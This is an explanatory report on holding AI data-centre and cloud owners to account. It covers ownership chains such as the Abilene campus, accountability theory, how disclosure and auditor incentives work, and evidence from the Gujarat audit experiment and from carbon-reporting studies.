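# Holding the owners of AI infrastructure to account: disclosure, audits and public oversight of data centres and cloud providers

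## AI data centres, their owners and what accountability means

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips on which companies train AI models and run them for users. The chips use a lot of electricity and give off heat that the operator must remove, often with water. These sites, their power supply and the cloud services through which companies rent out the chips make up AI infrastructure. A handful of companies own most of it. People who live beside the sites, share a grid with them or depend on their services often cannot find out how much power, water and computing the sites use, or for whom. Reporting laws, audits, outside measurement and direct supervision are attempts to change that. Judging any of these measures requires knowing which company holds which facts, and what it would mean for that company to answer for them.

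### From chip maker to user

The AI supply chain begins with companies such as Nvidia that design AI chips, and with the few manufacturers able to make them. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that a small number of firms, often just one, dominate each key step. Server assemblers build the chips into racks. The buyer is usually a cloud provider, a company that rents computing to others over a network. The largest, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. Either kind may own or lease its buildings. In a colocation arrangement, a landlord runs the building and the tenants own the servers inside. An AI developer such as OpenAI rents the computing capacity, or compute, and a person using its chatbot usually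 sees only the developer's name.

In practice the roles overlap. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents them out and develops its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the infrastructure they use. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Owners also rent from others, as Meta does through cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers, who may be two contracts away from the company that holds the machines.

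Those contracts determine who bears the loss when something fails. In *Who's Responsible for AI?*, Stein (2025) argues that most neocloud agreements shift risk to the customer. The article cites no contracts, so it is better evidence of lawyers' concerns than of what the agreements contain.

### Size and concentration

Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in "H100 equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100 chip; one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3. The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* that the total was above 15 million in January 2026 and needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

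The five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, 87% more than a year earlier, according to Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*. Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers was 26.8 cents per dollar of that spending, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier, so total spending is only a rough guide to how many chips a company has bought.

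How concentrated the sector looks depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Cloud revenue gives a different ranking. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group figures for the third quarter of 2026, when the market was worth $168 billion: Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share was 61%, down from 62% a year earlier. Google gained what Amazon lost, and the fast-growing neoclouds have so far taken little of the three leaders' combined share. Meta, one of the largest owners of AI chips, is not in the cloud ranking because it has no cloud division.

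All the ownership figures are estimates. Epoch AI builds them from company filings, analysts' guesses and press reports, and assigns chips to owners without strict legal criteria because developers and outside investors co-own some sites. Figures for how much computing capacity each developer uses are even less certain. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time in units of power. Its capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. For Google DeepMind, which shares its parent company's chips with cloud customers and advertising systems, Epoch AI can only narrow the December 2025 figure to between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

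### A campus in Abilene, Texas

Facts about who owns, runs and uses a data centre can be scattered across several sources, as one large site shows. In October 2024 the data centre developer Crusoe (2024) announced a 206-megawatt data centre in Abilene, on a campus belonging to another company, Lancium. Crusoe would design, build and operate it. The investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure and funds managed by the asset manager Blue Owl would sponsor it. Crusoe described the customer only as "a Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant". The trade publication Data Center Dynamics noted earlier reports that the tenant was Oracle. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis, in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), later disclosed a $2.3 billion construction loan arranged by JPMorgan Chase and connected the site to Stargate, the $500 billion building programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank,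 but still did not name the tenant.

OpenAI, in turn, did not mention Crusoe when it announced Stargate. *Unmentioned Stargate partner*, Asplund's investor research piece, notes the omission and states that Crusoe co-owns the site and leases it to Oracle. By June 2025 Oracle was delivering Nvidia racks, and the first AI workloads were running on Oracle's cloud, according to Converge Digest. The campus has at least three names, which Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Stargate Campus* lists as Stargate Site 1, Lancium Clean Campus and Crusoe Abilene Campus. Anyone searching public records under one name could easily miss records filed under the others.

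Because the companies divide the work, each has different information. Crusoe, as operator, can meter the electricity and water that enter the buildings. Oracle knows how many chips it has installed and who rents them. OpenAI knows which models it trains there and how many people use them. According to Heim and colleagues, a data centre operator sees little of a customer's work beyond the number and type of chips, the hours they run and the amount of internet traffic. A neighbour who wanted to know how much water went into answering chatbot questions would need figures from all three companies.

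Abilene is unusually well documented because its size and its political sponsors drew reporters. Smaller sites get less attention. In November 2026 Giga Energy signed a ten-year, $1 billion lease on a 60-megawatt data centre in Hunt County, Texas, where residents and officials have been debating how such sites affect power and water. Bacudo (2026), in *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease*, could identify the customer only as a US-based AI cloud provider. Other chains are shorter. For example, OpenAI is itself the tenant of a planned 10-gigawatt campus, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*.

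### Accountability, transparency and legibility

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or journalist. The actor has a duty, which may be informal, to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to test, whereas people often use the word as loose praise for decent conduct.

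Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some require only reporting and debate. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if none is ever imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely handing over information. The consequence can be a fine or just bad publicity, and it may be imposed by a different body from the one that examines. An audit office that exposes waste usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can act on its findings. This matters for data centres because many of those who examine them, such as researchers and hired auditors, have no power to punish.

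Transparency, the availability of information about an actor to people outside it, falls short of accountability. A data centre operator that published its monthly water use would be transparent. It would also be accountable if a county or a regulator could ask why the figure had doubled, decide whether the reason was good enough, and act if it was not. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from consultation, because accounting for conduct happens after the fact. By that test, a hearing held before a site gets its permit is consultation, while one on whether the owner kept the promises it made to get the permit is accountability.

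Bovens was writing about public officials in the European Union, who owe the public more explanation than private companies do. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) still found his model usable for 43 disputes over AI. They treat affected people, such as the local activists who blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri, as forums that demand answers from companies and authorities. They found that those challenged try to escape accountability by denying responsibility or harm, avoiding scrutiny, or making tactical concessions. Regulators can also fail, as when the facial recognition company Clearview AI did not comply with European privacy fines and had no establishment or assets in the EU to seize. Pi and colleagues picked well-documented, high-impact cases, so their work shows which tactics exist but not how common each one is.

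Legibility is a separate quality. Something is legible when it is recorded in standard categories that an outside authority can read, compare and act on. The idea comes from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott wrote that the premodern state was "partially blind". It knew little about its subjects' wealth, land or even identity, and had no common measure into which it could translate what it did know. Surnames, censuses and uniform weights and measures gave states this information and made it easier to tax and conscript people. Scott distrusted standard categories because they drop local detail that may turn out to matter. A yearly average of a data centre's water use, for instance, hides how much it draws in a dry August.

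A company can be transparent without being legible if it publishes a long environmental report that uses its own choice of units and gives only company-wide totals, with no figures for individual sites. A company that files a standard form in confidence can be legible to the regulator but opaque to everyone else. The European Union's recast Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, which requires larger data centres to report, is largely an attempt to make them legible.

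In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for a situation in which nobody can be made to answer for a decision. The blog A Working Library, in *Accountability sinks*, gives the example of a hotel where a distant executive cuts the cleaning staff. A guest finds the room unready, and the clerk at the desk can offer a voucher but cannot get the complaint back to the executive. Davies writes that a sink "has to break a link", so that the people affected by a decision cannot influence the system that made it. He adds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it.

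The rule gives an awkward result for a leased data centre. The landlord can alter the cooling plant, but the tenant's customer controls how hard the chips run and may have no dealings with the town. If a complaint stops with the landlord, it never reaches the customer who could change the workload. Companies split these roles for ordinary reasons of finance and expertise. A lease could still oblige the tenant to supply figures and respond to complaints, but somebody has to write that obligation in.

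### What outsiders ask to know

The demands on AI infrastructure companies come down to five kinds of information, and different publics want them.

| Information | Who wants it most | Who is likeliest to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and water use | Neighbours, bill payers, energy and environmental regulators | The company that runs the building, and its utilities |
| Amount of compute | AI regulators, security agencies | The cloud provider and the AI developer |
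| Identity of customers | Security agencies, export-control officials | The cloud provider; the landlord knows only its own tenant |
| Security | Customers, security agencies | The landlord for the building, the cloud provider for the servers |
| Ownership and market power | Competition regulators, customers | Owners, lenders and investors, each for their own contracts |

These publics do not all want the same degree of openness. A neighbour needs a published figure for one site. A security agency may want the same site's defences kept secret, and a cloud customer has good reason to keep its identity and workload private. Heim and colleagues, who favour using compute as a lever for governing AI, concede that every additional holder of such information raises the chance of a leak. To limit that risk, they propose that cloud providers check only customers who directly buy very large amounts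 of AI compute, which would leave ordinary consumers almost unaffected.

### The basic measures

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a facility's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. If a data centre's computing equipment draws a steady 100 megawatts and the whole site draws 120, its PUE is 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2. The extra 20 megawatts go to cooling and losses in power delivery. The ideal PUE is 1.0. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) notes that as operators pack more power into each rack, even small inefficiencies waste a great deal of energy in absolute terms. PUE doesn't measure size. If the site doubled in every respect, its PUE would still be 1.2, but the local grid would have to supply another 120 megawatts. PUE also doesn't measure the efficiency of the servers. Epoch AI estimates that a site draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips, but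 part of that overhead is inside the servers and the network, which PUE counts as computing.

Water usage effectiveness, or WUE, is the litres of water used per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the same equipment would use 876 million kilowatt-hours. If the site used 438 million litres of water, its WUE would be 438 ÷ 876 = 0.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Evaporating water is often a cheap way to save electricity on cooling, so an operator may be able to improve its PUE by worsening its WUE. Either number alone can therefore make a site look more efficient than it is.

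Compute, in the sense of work done, is the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, performed. If a cluster of 100,000 chips sustains 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip, it performs 10<sup>20</sup> a second in total and completes 8.64 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which this cluster would reach in about 28 hours. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, which the cluster would reach in under twelve days.

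Totals also depend on counting conventions. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents Epoch AI's database, counts a combined multiply-and-add step as two operations. Where a developer has published no total, the researchers estimate one, for example from the hardware and how long it ran. The highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a December 2026 note by Our World in Data. About half of the 1,102 models in the collection have no figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

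## Theories of how disclosure and oversight change behaviour

A law can make a data centre operator publish its water usage effectiveness (WUE) without requiring it to use less water. Supporters of such laws expect operators to save water because of how other people respond to the figure. Theories of disclosure differ over who those people are and whether they can do anything the operator would notice.

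### The disclosure cycle

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen policies that force companies and other organisations to publish specific facts in a standard form for a specific purpose, such as cleaner restaurants or less toxic pollution. They describe a cycle in which an organisation publishes information and its intended users take it into account and act differently. The organisation then notices the change, works out the reason and alters its conduct.

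A policy can affect behaviour without being effective. For example, shoppers might respond to a nutrition label by switching to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, which does not lower their risk of heart disease.

According to Fung and colleagues, people use information when they value it, understand it and receive it when they are making a decision. Los Angeles County makes restaurants post a hygiene grade in the window, where passers-by can see it as they choose where to eat, though even a clear grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant. US rules on workplace chemicals work much less well. Workers in one study understood only about 60% of the safety sheets, and many could not easily change jobs or persuade managers to use other chemicals.

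Similar conditions apply to the organisation. The users' response has to affect something it cares about and fit the way it makes decisions, and the organisation has to be able to interpret the response. A cereal maker whose sales fall because customers have read the sugar content may blame a rival's advertising instead.

Most people who live beside a data centre are not its customers, which puts them in a weaker position than diners in a town with only one restaurant.

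| Step | What has to be true | For neighbours of a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| The operator publishes | The figure is accurate and covers the right thing | A company-wide total does not show the draw on the local supply |
| Neighbours use the figure | They care, understand it and have a decision to make | They cannot switch supplier, but they can vote, complain or oppose a permit |
| The operator notices | Their response affects something it values | Neighbours who move away cost it nothing; losing an expansion costs it a lot |
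| The operator changes | It is able to, and does so in the intended direction | It can alter the cooling, but a tenant may control the workload |

The cycle of disclosure and response therefore has to work through politics. Fung and colleagues observe that polluting factories have little reason to care when residents leave, but some promised to cut pollution after bad publicity, demonstrations and complaints from their own employees. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) add that campaign groups can interpret complex figures and act on them, although a group's aims may differ from those of the people it claims to represent.

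US mortgage reporting is probably the closest parallel to data centre disclosure. Few borrowers look at a bank's lending data, and the bank can ignore the data in ordinary business. But when it wants to merge with another bank, regulators review its lending record, and community groups can use the data to object. A data centre owner is in a similar position when it needs planning permission or a bigger grid connection, so disclosing its water use should have more effect before an expansion than after one. By contrast, large US employers must give sixty days' notice of a plant closure, but by then the company has already decided, and workers can rarely change the decision.

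Weil and colleagues report that some chemical companies cut toxic pollution before the press and public had reacted to the figures they disclosed. When a law made chief executives sign their companies' pollution reports, some said they were seeing their company's total for the first time. If data centre executives behave the same way, the neighbours' weak position matters less.

Fung and colleagues recommend disclosure only for problems where missing information is a large part of the trouble, people agree on how to measure improvement, and uneven results are tolerable. They consider local pollution a good fit, because communities can reasonably differ over how much of it to accept in return for jobs. For greenhouse gases, they prefer measures such as tradable allowances, because a lack of information is not the main cause of global warming. By that reasoning, disclosure is more promising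 for a data centre's water use than for its carbon emissions. Security probably needs minimum standards as well as disclosure, because one badly protected site could allow a serious theft.

### Why good performers might disclose unprompted

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that market pressure can lead sellers to disclose information even when no law requires it. Economists call this process unraveling, and it begins with the best performer.

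Suppose three cloud providers offer the same contract but protect customers' data to different standards. The contract is worth $90 million to a customer if it comes from provider A, $50 million from B and $40 million from C. Customers know these three values but not which provider each belongs to. Each provider knows its own value and can prove it for free.

Suppose three providers, A, B and C, are worth $90 million, $50 million and $40 million to customers, but customers can't tell which is which. If all three stay silent, customers will pay the average, (90 + 50 + 40) ÷ 3 = $60 million. A can raise its price by $30 million by publishing proof of its value. Customers then know that the two silent providers are worth (50 + 40) ÷ 2 = $45 million on average, so B gains $5 million by publishing too. Customers can then infer C's value from its silence. A law requiring disclosure would add expense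 without giving customers any new information.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind this result and conclude that they often fail in real markets. Three of them visibly fail in the example.

- **Nobody can check the claims.** C can then say that it is as good as A. Customers learn to ignore all such claims, and every provider gets $60 million again.
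- **Proof is expensive.** Suppose it costs $15 million. A still publishes, because it keeps $75 million instead of $60 million. B would keep only $35 million, which is less than the $40 million it would get if customers mistook it for C. B and C both stay silent.
- **Customers do not notice silence.** Suppose proof is free again, but two-thirds of customers go on paying $60 million to any silent provider. By saying nothing, B gets an average of (⅔ × 60) + (⅓ × 45) = $55 million, which is better than the $50 million it would get by telling the truth.

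*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A county that deals with one data centre in a decade does not get that repeated feedback.

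For a data centre's neighbours, the unraveling argument fails at an earlier step, because it depends on buyers who will pay more for better quality. A cloud customer may well pay extra for security or reliability, but has much less reason to pay to protect a distant town's water supply. So the theory gives some reason to expect providers to disclose information about security voluntarily, but little reason to expect the same for water use at individual sites.

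It also assumes that each company knows its own performance. On a leased campus such as Abilene, where the operator, the cloud provider and the AI developer hold different facts, a company may not know. One that does know can then stay silent, because outsiders can't tell whether it lacks the information or is withholding it. Compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, because some of the models that Dranove and Jin review predict that a firm will measure less if it has to publish whatever it finds. A rule on water use would therefore need to require companies to meter their use as well as report it.

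The economists' work also includes an argument against mandatory disclosure. If a company stays silent only because publishing costs money, forcing it to publish wastes money overall. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written about AI developers, answers that companies already produce much of the information for their own operations. That seems right for electricity, which landlords commonly meter and charge to their tenants. It is less convincing for the water used to produce one chatbot answer, which no single company records.

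### Auditors whom the audited company pays

Checking a claim usually means hiring someone to do it. An auditor whom the audited company selects and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Dranove and Jin describe the same problem at bond-rating agencies, which earn their fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. Selling other services to the audited company can also compromise an auditor. Arthur Andersen sold consulting services to the energy trader Enron while auditing it, and after Enron collapsed, US regulators limited the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audit.

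The published result can be biased even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a site's true PUE is 1.30, and three auditors would arrive at 1.25, 1.30 and 1.35. An operator that can see all three drafts and choose which to publish will report 1.25. More competition among auditors gives the operator more drafts to choose from.

An auditor's reputation is also an unreliable safeguard. Outsiders may need years to tell an honest mistake from a favour, and in some models a certifier builds a good name in order to exploit it later. A reputation among clients can even reward leniency. American garages that test vehicle emissions, for example, can win customers by being known for easy passes. Some motor vehicle departments respond by testing the inspectors anonymously, though the departments then need supervision themselves. Simply disclosing a conflict of interest may backfire, because readers tend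 not to discount the advice enough and the adviser may feel freer to exaggerate.

In one model that Dranove and Jin review, reputation is enough to keep credit raters honest only when much of their income comes from rating simple assets. If the same holds for data centres, hired auditors should be more reliable when checking reported electricity use, which they can compare with meter readings and utility bills, than when checking the security of a large cloud service.

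The most direct remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all operators, much as researchers arranged for factories in an experiment in Gujarat, India. Auditors might still worry about their careers or hope for a job with a company they inspect, but their next fee would no longer depend on that company's approval.

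### The sceptics' case

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute the idea that seeing inside a system gives people the power to govern it. Exposure can shame an organisation into changing only if the organisation is vulnerable to shame. If it is not, and nothing follows, the public may just become more cynical. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it, often against an organisation with far greater resources. A resident might learn exactly how much water a data centre uses but have no limit to enforce, because its permit does not set one.

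*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in laws that require disclosure about AI training data. The required information may not serve the law's stated purpose, regulators may have no way to check it, and publishing it may change neither what developers do nor what the public understands. Data centre reporting laws could have the same weaknesses. For example, a law meant to protect a local aquifer would have the first weakness if it required a company to report only its worldwide water use.

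James C. Scott argues in *Seeing Like a State* that standard categories lose local detail and can lead people to remake the world to fit them. He describes German foresters who measured a forest only by its timber, then planted rows of a single species to match their tables. The first crop did well, but later ones suffered because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and variety that kept the soil healthy. Operators who manage to a single ratio, such as PUE, could make a similar mistake by using more water to lower it.

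Scott was equally worried about how the holder of the records could use them. A government could build a register of large cloud customers to detect dangerous AI projects, and later use it to watch its critics or cut off their cloud access.

Canada's register of government AI systems, first released in November 2025, shows how the design of a form determines what readers can see. Das, Tessono and colleagues (*Bureaucratic Silences*, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found plenty about technical capabilities and efficiency, but little about the judgement officials exercise, the training they need or how they handle uncertainty. They call the result "visibility without contestability". Because they studied the entries and not attempts to challenge the systems, they do not establish whether a fuller register would have helped anyone.

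*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside an organisation that has to keep records. It adapts the information scholar Philip Agre's theory of how companies reorganise work so that computers can track it. For water reporting, the process would go roughly like this. Somebody decides which events count as water use and writes rules for combining them into a yearly total. Managers instruct staff to follow the rules, and engineers install meters and software. Auditors then study the records and revise the rules. During this process, employees start managing what the records show, as well as the water itself. For example, if the rules counted only mains water, an operator could lower its reported total by drilling a well.

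When employers began counting badge swipes to measure office attendance, for example, some workers swiped in and left right away. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours.

Chappidi and colleagues also surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the change positive. But 23 reported that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues altering data in bulk to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit. Nearly half said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. The survey is good evidence that evasion happens. But the respondents came from an online panel, most had five years' experience or less, and they were describing their own workplaces, so their answers are a poor guide to how often evasion would happen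 at data centres.

### How far the replies succeed

Defenders of disclosure concede much of Ananny and Crawford's argument. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts that transparency guarantees neither accountability nor redress. It argues that public disclosure nonetheless makes accountability much more likely, because governments, journalists, civil society groups and researchers can all work from the same facts. Fung and colleagues present disclosure as a complement to other regulation. Information can also help people obtain powers they lack. For example, a council is unlikely to write a sensible water limit into a permit if it does not know how much water such sites use. Ananny and Crawford's objection remains strong against laws that require publication but give no one the means to act on it.

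Scott's warning applies less to data centre operators than to their customers and employees. He was mostly describing powerful states that measured weaker subjects, whereas a town that demands water-use figures from a large company is the weaker party. The operator also already has standardised records, so secrecy would not protect any local way of life. But records of who rents computing, or of what each technician did on a shift, expose people who may have little power.

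As for accountability capture, oversight is meant to change what an organisation does, and most respondents who saw a change welcomed it. It is difficult to choose measures that are hard to improve without improving what they are meant to track. This usually means collecting several measures at once and having someone other than the operator check at least one.

### Predictions that evidence can test

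The theories disagree enough for evidence to count against some of them.

- **Voluntary disclosure.** If unraveling works, the best operators will publish figures for individual sites without a law, and silent ones will lose business. If it fails, companies will publish flattering figures, withhold others and perhaps stop reporting when their results get worse.
- **Timing and leverage.** The disclosure cycle implies that figures will change conduct most when an operator still needs something, such as a permit, a grid connection or a large contract. They should have little effect on a finished site that needs nothing further.
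- **Auditor independence.** Auditors whom a third party assigns and pays should report worse results than those whom the company hires. If the two groups report the same results on similar sites, the conflict of interest matters less than the theory suggests.
- **Gaming.** If the critics of measurement are right, reported figures will improve faster than outside measurements of the same sites, and performance will slip on whatever the law leaves out.
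- **Consequences.** On the sceptics' account, publication will change little unless some body can impose a cost. Sustained improvement after publicity alone, confirmed by outside measurement, would be strong evidence against them.

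## Experiments with disclosure and auditing in other industries

There appears to be no causal study of disclosure by data centres, though economists have started to measure the effects of the sites. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) follows US counties from 2010 to 2024 to see how data centres affect local power capacity, and *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates how household electricity prices change when data centre capacity doubles. Neither examines whether operators behave differently once they have to publish their figures.

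Most data centre reporting laws are too new to show whether they work. The EU's directive dates from 2023. In April 2026 the US Energy Information Administration was still moving towards its first mandatory national survey of data centre energy use, according to TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026). The best evidence on disclosure and auditing therefore comes from textile factories, power plants, mines and office buildings.

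### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire environmental auditors. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and files a report with the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

The rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their licence for false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

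Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the factories at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
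- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers re-measured pollution at some of these factories too, without warning the auditors. The results for airborne particles show how bad the old system was. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

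| Factories | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particle limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed 29% of readings. The reform cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems simultaneously also reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them under the reform, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

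About six months after the last audits, the factories were also polluting less than the other factories, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The fall in air pollution and the increase in the share of readings within the legal limits were both too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit.

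The pollution result is less certain than the result on false reports, because a few very dirty factories in the comparison group enlarge it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because other samples from the same factories also showed high pollution.

The experiment also cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every reformed factory got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers did not introduce it at random. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, an assigned auditor on a low fee would still skip measurements, and re-measuring would do little good if factories could keep hiring lenient auditors.

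Under the reform, as under the existing system, about 30% of factories filed no audit report in a given year. Gujarat's regulator also already had real power, and had disconnected the utilities of about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment. Factories therefore had reason to fear an honest audit, which would matter much less in a place where nobody acts on the report.

### How difference-in-differences works

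Governments rarely choose at random which companies a law covers, so researchers often estimate a law's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. They compare how much an outcome changed among organisations the law covers with how much it changed among similar organisations it doesn't cover.

Suppose one state makes its data centres publish their water use and a neighbouring state does not.

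| | Before the law | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 500 million litres | 600 million litres | +20% |
| State without it | 400 million litres | 520 million litres | +30% |

If consumption in the first state would otherwise have grown at the same rate as in the second, its data centres would have used 500 × 1.3 = 650 million litres. They used 600 million, so the estimated effect of the law is a reduction of 50 ÷ 650 = 7.7%.

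A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a 20% increase in water use and made the law look ineffective. But the two-state estimate is valid only if water use in both states would have followed the same trend without the law, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years, and look for anything else that changed for only one of them.

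Under this method, a law can also count as reducing water use when total use rises. The law in the example reduced water use by 7.7%, even though the data centres took 100 million litres more from the state's rivers and aquifers than before.

### Carbon figures in UK annual reports

Since October 2013, UK law has required listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 UK companies with 104 listed companies from other western European countries between 2009 and 2018. The UK companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others'. Their gross margins (sales minus the cost of goods sold, as a share of sales) did not change significantly.

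The law made very little new information public. The EU's carbon market already published verified emissions for each factory, so anyone could have worked out a company's total by matching factories to their owners. More than two-thirds of the UK companies were also reporting voluntarily to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects such figures. The law added a single total in a document that the board has to approve. It may have worked much like the American law that made chief executives sign their companies' pollution reports.

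The carbon market's records are a strength of the study because outside parties verified them in the same way before and after the law. However, the sample of 24 companies is small, and the same law also made them report on other matters, including wider environmental issues and human rights. The carbon market entered a new phase in the same year, though this affected both groups. Downar and colleagues could not rule out that companies moved emissions to factories outside Europe.

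Estimates of the size of the effect have also varied. An earlier draft of *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* put the reduction in emissions at 14–18% and found a 9% rise in production costs. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated a reduction of about 16% for the same law, using voluntary reports and commercial estimates of emissions. All the estimates show a reduction, but the 8% figure looks more precise than it is.

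The reduction was smaller at companies with many sites, several lines of business and a large share of their emissions abroad, which matters for large technology companies.

### Three studies of one American programme

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires industrial sites to report their emissions, in most cases if they emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year, but does not limit those emissions. The sites began measuring in 2010, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in January 2012.

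*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) covers factories and other industrial sites but not power plants. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) covers only power plants. *Under Pressure?* (Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues, 2022) covers whole companies, including their operations abroad. All three papers use difference-in-differences.

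| Study | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tomar | US sites against Canadian sites, 2010–2013 | Emissions fell 7.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Power plants in the programme against exempt plants, 2004–2018 | Carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour fell 7% at plants in the programme |
| Bauckloh and colleagues | Affected companies against unaffected ones, 2007–2016 | Emissions relative to business activity improved; total emissions did not |

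The benefit looks smaller when a study covers more than the reporting plants. One reason, Yang and colleagues found, is that companies that owned both reporting and exempt power plants cut their emission rates at the reporting plants but raised them by 25–56% at the exempt ones. The exempt plants are small, so these percentages alone don't show that the increases cancelled out the reductions. For example, a 7% cut at a plant that emits a million tonnes avoids 70,000 tonnes, while a 56% rise at one that emits 20,000 tonnes adds only 11,200. But the later journal version of the study reports that the reduction no longer holds for companies as a whole.

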